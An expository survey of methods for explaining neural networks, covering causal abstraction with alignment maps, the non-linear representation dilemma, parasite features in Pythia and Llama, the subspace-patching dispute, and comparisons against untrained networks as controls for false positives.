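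The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Researchers use rotations because they assume that networks store information in directions, a view known as the linear representation hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues found an exception in small networks they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of an activation encoded the symbol, while its order of magnitude encoded the position. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Still, a researcher who allows only rotations will miss any variable that a network stores in another way.

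*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction and allows any one-to-one map from a layer's activations to a list of numbers of the same length. The values swapped in must be ones that the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier swaps. The paper proves that for any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, there is an alignment map under which the algorithm abstracts the network exactly.

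| Assumption | What it requires | Is it plausible for trained networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could list the possible inputs one by one | Yes, for text and digital images |
| Injective layers | Different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer | Probably, for language models; other designs can merge inputs |
| Surjective layers | From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Usually, though a few tokens may be unreachable |
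| Matchable orderings | The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Yes, for short algorithms and large networks |
| A network that solves the task | Its answer is right on every input | Only approximately, for most real tasks |

Injectivity is the least obvious of these, because a neuron that turns all negative sums into zero discards information, and so does a layer with few neurons. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights still almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that a similar property holds beyond random initialisation. For their small trained networks, Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs, repeated the check ten times with different random seeds, and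 found no two inputs with the same activations.

Surjectivity can fail in language models because they compute scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers. Some tokens may then never get the highest score, whatever the activations. Grivas and colleagues looked for such tokens and concluded they are rare in practice.

Under the ordering assumption, the claim that a network matches an algorithm still has a little content, because a network with 12 layers can't match an algorithm that needs 50 successive steps. In much the same way, Newman's objection left Russell's claims about structure with only the number of things in the world as their content.

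### How the proof builds the map

The proof works through the network layer by layer. Its main idea is already visible with one layer and one stored value.

1. Number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. By injectivity, each produces its own activations in the layer.
2. Let the map translate the activations for input 17 into the list (17, 17, …, 17), those for input 42 into (42, 42, …, 42), and so on. Every coordinate now identifies the whole input. (The proof allows any code with this property.)
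3. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's stored value. Since the coordinate identifies the input, a look-up table can give the stored value for that input, whatever it is.
4. Swap the first coordinate from input 42 into input 17. The result is (42, 17, …, 17), which no ordinary input produces. It contains everything needed to work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap.
5. Choose activations that make the network give that answer, and that no input or other swap already uses. Let the reversed map translate (42, 17, …, 17) into those activations.

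Step 5 always succeeds. By surjectivity, at least one setting of the layer's activations leads to the required answer. A small enough change to that setting leaves the answer the same, so uncountably many nearby settings also work. The inputs and swaps use only countably many settings, so an unused one always remains.

Let input 17 be (A, B, C, C) and input 42 be (D, D, E, F). The map for the left-equality algorithm sends the mixed list to activations that make the network answer "true", while the map for the first-object algorithm sends the same list to activations that make it answer "false". The network is the same in both cases, and it affects the result of a swap only by having some activations that lead to each answer. The builder of the map uses the algorithm to choose among those activations.

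Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the choice of coordinate is also arbitrary. A perfect match under such a map gives no reason to locate the left comparison in the first coordinate rather than the ninth. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents a variable.

The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but a 16-bit number on a computer has only 65,536 possible values, too few to identify every text. A practical version would have to use a block of coordinates and find enough spare activations for each answer. Large layers have so many possible states that limited precision alone is unlikely to give an unrestricted claim empirical content, though finding the map would be difficult.

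### What happened when they trained the maps

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could find powerful maps of this kind. They compared three types: one used the neurons as they are, one applied an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and one used a reversible neural network, whose power depends on the number and width of its layers. They measured accuracy on new swaps.

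On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave the same pattern as in 2023. Both algorithms that store equalities matched well in early layers and much worse in the third. With the reversible networks, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent location of the equalities depended on the type of map. The rotation results alone might suggest that the network computes the equalities early and has combined them by the third layer.

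They then applied the maps to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the algorithm with both equalities, the most powerful map reached over 80% accuracy on the first layer in the best of five runs. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy. So a powerful map's accuracy is nearly useless as a sign of learning, but how powerful a map must be to reach a given accuracy does reflect what the network has learned.

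A related experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was

((x1 = x2) and (x3 = x4)) or ((x3 = x4) and (x5 = x6))

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets and combines the results with "or". The other checks whether x3 = x4 and whether at least one of the outer pairs matches, then combines the results with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that swaps between particular neurons had the effects that the first algorithm predicts, and trained another in the same way on the second algorithm. When the matching used rotations, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly, while the first network scored about 75% on the second algorithm and the second network about 65% on the first. When the matching used reversible networks, these differences almost or entirely disappeared.

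This is better evidence against unrestricted maps than the result for random networks, because here there is a right answer and the test no longer finds it. It also shows that restricted maps can have real content, since a rotation's score of 75% would have refuted the claim that the first network used the second algorithm.

### An untrained language model that passes

The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model must identify who receives something. One text introduces Juana and Kristi, who have found a mango, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. If a swap replaces that stored fact with its value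 from a text in which the first person gives, the answer should change to "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a reversible network as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched the untrained version of every model. The two smallest models matched less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these models' activations had become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

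A network can perfectly match an algorithm for a task that the network can't do. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the proof needs this assumption only for runs without a swap, where the map can't change the network's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy scores the runs with a swap, where the map can produce activations that lead to the right name even if the network would never reach them by itself.

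The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The results at different stages depended heavily on the map:

| Alignment map | Match with the algorithm during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
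| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The rotation's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the model therefore stores the fact in a direction, but say that they can't justify this formally. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even this simple map may have learned part of the task itself.

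Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A simple map may miss what a network stores, but a powerful one may match the algorithm to the network whatever it stores, and researchers have no agreed way to balance accuracy against complexity. They had the same argument about probes several years earlier, when it became clear that a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of reading it off the activations, and they never settled it. Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the map case by case, and using rotations when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear.

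### A map that exists but can't be found

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. The map in the proof is in effect an infinite look-up table, and building it requires already knowing how the network responds to every activation. A researcher has to learn a map from a limited number of swaps that also works on new ones.

All three kinds of map stayed at about 50% on the first-object algorithm, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues found that the reversible network never got above 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million swaps, so it was not just failing on new data. When they cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, the network could memorise them, reaching over 99%.

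The trained network had also made the table harder to learn. In its third layer, the closest inputs with the same two equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in at least one equality, a ratio of about 45. In the raw inputs, that ratio was only about 2. The network had pushed together the inputs that it treats alike, so it barely kept the individual objects distinct. Some maps partly matched the first-object algorithm early in training, especially in the third layer, but this match later faded.

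The failure is therefore evidence about the trained network. The theorem already guarantees that some map matches the first-object algorithm, so that claim is uninformative. The more specific prediction that a reversible network of this size, trained on 1.28 million swaps, would match it was false. Limiting the map and training it on plenty of data restored some of the empirical content that the theorem takes away.

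For the Pythia models, the maps did work on sentences outside the training set, but those sentences reused names from it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model failed. On the trained model, the reversible network still matched the algorithm perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. The match seems to have depended on particular names only in the untrained model.

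A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, though. Sutter and colleagues separately checked five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start. The search found no good map for one version, even though that version had learned the task. They attribute this to poor training of the map, which they had not tuned extensively. A researcher who gets a low score has to rule out that explanation before concluding that the network doesn't use the algorithm.

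### Rocks and automata

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace it from Hilary Putnam's early proposal that a system carries out a computation if one can map its physical states to computational states so that the transitions correspond.

Putnam himself in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, argued that such a view makes computation trivial. Suppose a program passes through states P, Q, P and R. A rock on a table is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, as it warms up or cools down. If we call its first and third states P, its second Q and its fourth R, the rock has "run" the program. Anyone can do this for any program and any object that keeps changing, so saying that the rock computes doesn't rule anything out.

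In 1996 David Chalmers answered that the mapping must also preserve causal relations. He described a computation as a machine whose state has several components. To carry it out, an object needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock describe only one history, so they give no reason to think that the rock would have moved to the right next state if it had started in a different one.

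Interchange interventions seem to provide the causal test Chalmers asked for. Researchers put part of a network into a state it wouldn't otherwise have been in and check whether the rest responds as the algorithm requires. The labelled rock fails this test, but the 2025 theorem shows that a network passes it for every algorithm that meets the theorem's assumptions. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the theorem is therefore an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

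One could defend Chalmers by requiring the parts to be physical ones, such as neurons. The proof would then fail, because it needs the freedom to invent new coordinates. But this requirement would also rule out many good explanations. For the two-equalities algorithm, the best match based on individual neurons reached only 73%, while a simple rotation reached 100%. One could instead require a "natural" mapping, but would then have to say what makes a mapping natural, a difficulty that the replies to Newman already faced.

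### Control without prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

They illustrate the gap with a circuit for the task with two pairs, where the answer is "true" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. One part of the circuit, D1, records whether the left pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit depends on it. Another part, D2, computes the answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Checking whether D1 equals D2 reveals whether the right pair matches. Relabelling the circuit this way is reversible and turns it into the two-equalities algorithm. On their account the circuit therefore implements that algorithm, though many people would disagree.

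The relabelling makes interventions more complicated. To set the left comparison to "different", an experimenter has to change D1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that ignores the first two inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the algorithm is still a guide to controlling the circuit, because the experimenter can use it to predict the result of each of these operations, and the operations can be combined without interfering with one another. If explaining something means being able to manipulate it and to say what would happen if things were different, then the unusual map is acceptable.

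They think people usually want more than this. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, they want to know what it will do after further training, and most tasks have no sharp boundary. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to do the task with arrows too. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. An algorithm matched through a map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives little reason to expect success on new cases like this. The need to predict new behaviour therefore limits which maps are worth using.

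Controlling a network's answer through the map in the proof is not evidence for one algorithm over another. An experimenter who can set a layer to any activations, and knows one setting that leads to "true" and another that leads to "false", already has complete control over the answer without the map. The map organises such settings under the names of the algorithm's variables. That may be convenient, but the person who built the map chose that organisation and could have organised the settings just as well for a rival algorithm.

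Geiger, Harding and Icard are also somewhat reassured by the difficulty of finding the maps, which they say even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn. This fits the result for the first-object algorithm but not most of the others. Reversible networks did learn maps for both equality algorithms at every layer, and for untrained language models, so the triviality is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

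Their appeal to prediction is better supported. The experiment with new names is close to the test they propose, and it gave the result they would expect. The trained model passed and the untrained one failed, although both had matched the algorithm perfectly on familiar names. But the experiment tested only one algorithm on one model size, and the new texts differed from the old ones mainly in their names.

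It also matters which unobserved behaviour the explanation has to predict. The untrained model's map succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who tested only those would have counted a random network as a success. Similarly, in the tests on networks with known algorithms, reversible networks matched the wrong algorithm almost as well as the right one on swaps that were not in the training data, because those swaps involved the same kind of input. If researchers choose the range of new inputs after seeing the results, they can always dismiss a failure as outside the range or keep widening the range until a rival explanation fails.

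To have definite content, a claim must therefore specify the type and size of map, the inputs for training it, the new inputs for testing it and the lowest acceptable accuracy. For example, a researcher could claim that a reversible network of a certain size, trained as the map on sentences with one set of names, will score at least 95% on sentences with another set. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the trained 410-million-parameter model met that standard but the untrained one did not. Without these details, the claim that the network implements the algorithm would have passed the ordinary test for both models.

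Geiger, Harding and Icard do not say which maps researchers should allow, and expect the answer to depend on the kind of system and task. They see some reason to favour linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily use information in linear form. The rotations that picked out the right algorithm in the specially trained networks support this preference. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can match an algorithm by linking directions that have no causal connection when the network runs normally.

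## False features that pass with simple maps

A linear map allows much less freedom than the maps in the 2025 theorem, because it applies the same weighted sums to every swap, while the builder of an unrestricted map can choose a separate outcome for each one. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that an algorithm can still match a network under a linear map even if the network does not follow that algorithm. A linear map can join two unrelated directions in the network's activations, one that separates the inputs into classes and one that steers the output. The pair then passes the swap test as though it were a single feature, which they call a parasite feature.

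### How gender can seem to control a verb

Sutter and colleagues start by imagining a language model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They then imagine a copy with an extra neuron in one layer that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The copy behaves exactly like the original on every text, but a researcher can find a linear map under which the subject's gender seems to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

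Two numbers are enough to see how. Let d be the activation of the extra neuron, −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Let s be the quantity that the model uses to choose the verb, which is plural whenever s is above 0. Every test sentence is about one man or one woman, so s is always −1. The researcher translates d and s into two new coordinates:

u = d

v = s − d

This map is linear and reversible, because d = u and s = u + v. The proposed algorithm stores the subject's gender, then writes a singular verb for a man and a plural verb for a woman. To test it, the researcher lets u stand for gender, copies u from one sentence into another, and leaves the second sentence's v unchanged.

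| Base sentence | Source of u | u | v | s = u + v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | The woman next to the counter | +1 | 0 | +1 | are |
| The woman next to the counter | The man next to the counter | −1 | −2 | −3 | is |

The algorithm predicts both verbs correctly, yet d has no effect on the output. If the researcher changes d from −1 to +1 in the first sentence and leaves s unchanged, the model still writes "is". The swap works because d is part of v. When d rises by 2 and s − d stays constant, s must also rise by 2, so the map itself creates the link between gender and number.

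A run without a swap would refute the algorithm, because the model writes "The woman next to the counter is" where the algorithm requires a plural verb. A swap between two sentences about women would refute it for the same reason, since s stays at −1. But interchange intervention accuracy doesn't count runs without a swap, and in their own agreement experiment, Sutter and colleagues required only that same-gender swaps leave the output unchanged.

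### What the theorem requires

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer meets three conditions:

1. One direction steers the output. States beyond a threshold on one side give one output, and states beyond a threshold on the other side give the other.
2. One direction separates the inputs into two classes, with a gap between them.
3. These are different directions, and the inputs within each class lie close together compared with their distance from the steering threshold.

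The last condition is necessary because a linear map multiplies all differences along a direction by the same factor. With v = s − 3d, a swap between genders would move s by 6 instead of 2, but a swap between two slightly different masculine sentences would also have three times the effect. In the example, the map has to turn a difference of 2 in d into a change of more than 1 in s. If two masculine sentences could differ by 2 in d, some swaps between them would make the verb plural.

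None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. For swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output stays the same, so a complete match also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers when nothing is swapped. The model in the example doesn't give those answers, but a model that can already perform the task does.

Rotations are safer because they can't enlarge distances. In the example, the best rotation moves s by half the difference in d, from −1 to 0, which is just short of making the verb plural. If d were −1.5 and +1.5 instead, s would reach 0.5 and the verb would become plural. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions on how far apart the classes must be.

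### Verbs in Pythia and sums in Llama

The experiments used maps only slightly more powerful than rotations. Each map rotated a layer's activations and then applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The swap replaced one of these two coordinates.

The first task was the one in the thought experiment, run on the language model Pythia-1b. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the maps made gender appear to affect the verb strongly in new sentences, and more strongly than rotations did. The difference between the two kinds of map varied by model. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap using one of these maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations had found parasite features there too.

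To see what the maps had found in Pythia, the researchers moved sentences to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the verb changed. Masculine and feminine sentences lay apart, but both were in a region where the verb stayed the same. The verb changed along a direction at right angles to the one that separated them. The researchers then trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement, which the model does perform. The singular sentences already lay in the region for singular verbs, and the plural sentences in the region for plural verbs. Since both results came from the same kind of map, the difference is good evidence that the first feature was false.

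This false feature is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would have believed that gender controls the number of a verb. The second task is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that 7 + 4 produces a carry, then add 1 to the tens digit. If so, replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, where there is none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A public benchmark for interpretability methods includes this carry as a variable to look for. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more powerful maps succeeded, and a researcher could easily have reported this as the discovery of the carry.

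Sutter and colleagues also trained maps that treat the carry as worth a number n from 1 to 9, instead of 10. With n = 7, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 91 − 7 = 84. Every one of these maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses a carry worth 10.

They also ablated the two coordinates. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The model hardly needs these coordinates to add. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for ablated parts, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the coordinates are unused. The model might also store a carry elsewhere, or in a form that no linear map can find.

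They define a parasite feature as a combination of "causally independent" directions, but admit that they can't say precisely what independence means inside a network. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but a carry and a tens digit are closely related, so the case against the carry feature depends on the plotted outputs, the other values of n and the ablation.

In a third task, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding." A map made the judgment seem to depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data, yet a swap still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. New names had exposed the false match in an untrained Pythia model, but new words did not expose it here, because Llama already separates food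 from entertainment for those words and the steering direction doesn't depend on the particular words.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a narrower version of this problem. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2h2 + h3

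Here h1 has no effect on the output. Changing h2 would affect it, but h2 is zero on every input, so only h3 carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying h3 from the source gives an output of 5, as expected. But copying only the component along the diagonal between h1 and h2 also gives 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, so this adds 2 to each neuron. The output is then 2 × 2 from h2 plus 1 from h3.

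Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They searched for a single direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. One search covered the neurons of an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. The other covered the residual stream, the list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A value above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

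| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP layer, the "ineffective part" is the part that doesn't change the layer's output. Much of the layer's activity can change without affecting the output, because the layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers. For the residual stream, the ineffective part is the part that three attention heads known to do the task can't read. Removing the ineffective part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and swapping everything in the layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The search found an even more effective direction after Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They concluded that the MLP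 direction was an illusion and the residual-stream direction was real.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that removing the ineffective part can make a direction that everyone accepts fail the test. When they did this to h3 in the three-neuron network, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to full length, which brings the output back to 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the false diagonal, because the output depends on only one weighted sum of the neurons. The three-neuron network therefore doesn't support the test in either form. The test is more informative in GPT-2, since the layer passes on hundreds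 of numbers and the two directions gave very different results.

Wu and colleagues also found that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and took this to mean that the search had found nothing. But a direction can weaken the model's preference without changing its answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the smaller effect still matters because several parts of the network share the signal, and three parts with effects of this size would together change the answer.

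In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction might mean only "return the source's answer". The objection is fair for that experiment, but the experiment on names tested directions on new names and sentences.

The two groups still disagree about whether to call these directions illusions. Wu and colleagues see them as facts about the network's geometry, and argue that a network that copies its input can do so in more than one way at once. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the three-neuron layer would give the false diagonal the role of h3. For GPT-2, they argue that such a direction probably exists in every MLP layer between two parts that pass information through the residual stream, whatever the layer's weights. It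 would be surprising if all those layers were involved in the task.

Parasite features strengthen the case against relying on swaps. The carry feature can't be dismissed as the result of a failed search, because the maps worked on new sums. And if a map makes gender control the verb in a model where gender normally doesn't, it is hard to accept that the map reveals how the model chooses verbs.

### Activations that no input produces

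In the three-neuron network, the false swap sets h2 to 2, a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often create such unnatural states. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that some swaps will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce unnatural states in practice.

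An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In one example, three neurons feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class B input makes the score positive, as a researcher would expect. But for one of the two class B inputs, the whole score comes from a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A researcher can ignore the hidden pathway if they claim only that the added vector controls the output, but not if they claim to have found how the network recognises class A.

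One paper suggests adding a term to the training of an alignment map that keeps swapped states close to natural states with the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term made the swapped states more natural without reducing accuracy. The paper acknowledges that staying close to natural states doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

It doesn't rule out parasite features either. In the worked example, s = −3 may be unnatural, but a plural subject would produce a value like s = +1. The swap can therefore put the network in a state that is common for other sentences but wrong for the current one.

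Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether a search would use a false route if one were available. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the test sentences, then switched them off to see which successful swaps depended on them. On one task, choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful swaps found by distributed alignment search relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways drove neurons outside their normal range. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, the share was at most 7%. These figures show how easily a search finds false routes, but not how common such routes are in ordinary models.

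### Telling a false feature from a real one

High accuracy on swaps is therefore not enough to show that a feature is real, even with a simple map. The experiments on parasite features and subspace patching used five additional checks, each of which can miss a false feature.

| Check | Sign of a false feature | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the output over the coordinates found | Both classes of input lie where the output stays the same | Hard to apply to a variable spread over many coordinates |
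| Train the same kind of map for an absurd effect | The map achieves that too | Discredits the accuracy score, but doesn't show whether the feature exists |
| Ablate the coordinates | The network does the task about as well as before | Impossible if the network can't do the task, as with gender and verb number |
| Remove the ineffective part of the direction | Most of the effect disappears | Can miss a parasite feature if the network uses the separating direction for something else |
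| Swap the whole component | The effect disappears or reverses | Two real features that normally cancel out would give the same result |

Liu and Chen also tried to detect false successes by measuring how far a swapped state lies from natural ones, but this worked badly. They scored how reliably the distance ranked false successes above real ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. On the task with "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the real successes did, perhaps because a small change to the state was enough to activate a planted pathway.

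Their own test instead restricts each neuron in the later layers to the range of activations seen in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways drove neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better on some tasks and failed on others. Parasite features may be among the hard cases, because a steering direction that is active on ordinary text needn't push any later neuron out of range.

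In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps by standard methods depended on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where about 30% of successes looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to hold the real feature. These results are reassuring about false features that depend on out-of-range neurons, but the same measurement detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that used planted pathways within the normal range.

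Another precaution is to avoid choosing directions by their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for groups of coordinates with as little information in common as possible. This method would reject the map in the worked example. On ordinary sentences, v is 0 whenever the subject is masculine and −2 whenever it is feminine, so u can be worked out exactly from v. The original quantities d and s pass, because s is the same for both genders. But real features can also depend on each other. Features for French text and French names would often be active together, and a strict independence requirement would count that against both.

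## Comparison with untrained networks

Researchers can test whether a method can fail to find an explanation by running all of it on a system known to lack what it is meant to find, usually an untrained network. If the method returns an explanation there too, a similar explanation of a trained network is weak evidence that training produced the mechanism. Some popular methods fail this check, including the alignment maps that matched an algorithm to untrained Pythia models even though the models couldn't do the task.

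### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of the scan's many small volumes, or voxels, separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, about 10 will pass.

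Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods can produce false positives, much as an fMRI analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. They gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a BERT model with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence, and computed the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on better than chance.

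Chance could explain the correlations. Three hundred sentences allow up to 299 components, so even if none of them had anything to do with sentiment, about 15 would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level. The probe probably succeeds for another reason. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to distinguish "wonderful" from "awful". The analogy with the salmon is therefore imperfect, because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs. Méloux and colleagues also think the problem in interpretability is more fundamental than a missing correction, because the same data often fit several incompatible explanations.

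### Controls before 2020

The 2018 study of saliency maps had already used random weights as a control. Probing researchers did the same at about that time and found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control that leaves the network alone and randomises the task. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and measured a probe's selectivity:

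selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on random tags, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 65%. The first probe is slightly more accurate on real parts of speech, but it could have reached 97% largely by memorising words, so the simpler probe's result is better evidence that the network represents parts of speech in an accessible form.

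### A test against many random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with untrained networks into a formal test that works for any method with a numerical score:

1. Choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record T.
3. Make B randomised versions of the network.
4. Run the whole method again on each version, including any training of probes or autoencoders.
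5. Count how many versions score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of versions scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were another random version, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, where B is the number of random versions. A small p is therefore evidence that the trained network differs from the random versions. With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 1%. Twenty are enough for a 5% threshold, since 1/21 is about 4.8%.

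They applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and the effects are much smaller |
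| Latitude and longitude of named places, from Pythia-160M | Far better, even from the word embeddings alone | The final layers are significantly better |

At a 5% threshold, the sentiment result would mean that at every layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and the probes used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger test might detect it.

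For the place names, the randomised networks kept their trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the embeddings passed through the random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing might credit the whole result to the layers, even though most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

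### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained and untrained networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions.

| Version | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the model's original random weights, from before training |
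| Re-randomised, including embeddings | They replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared |

In the noise control, each word gets a different embedding every time it appears, so features have no consistent words to respond to. A valid score should be near chance here.

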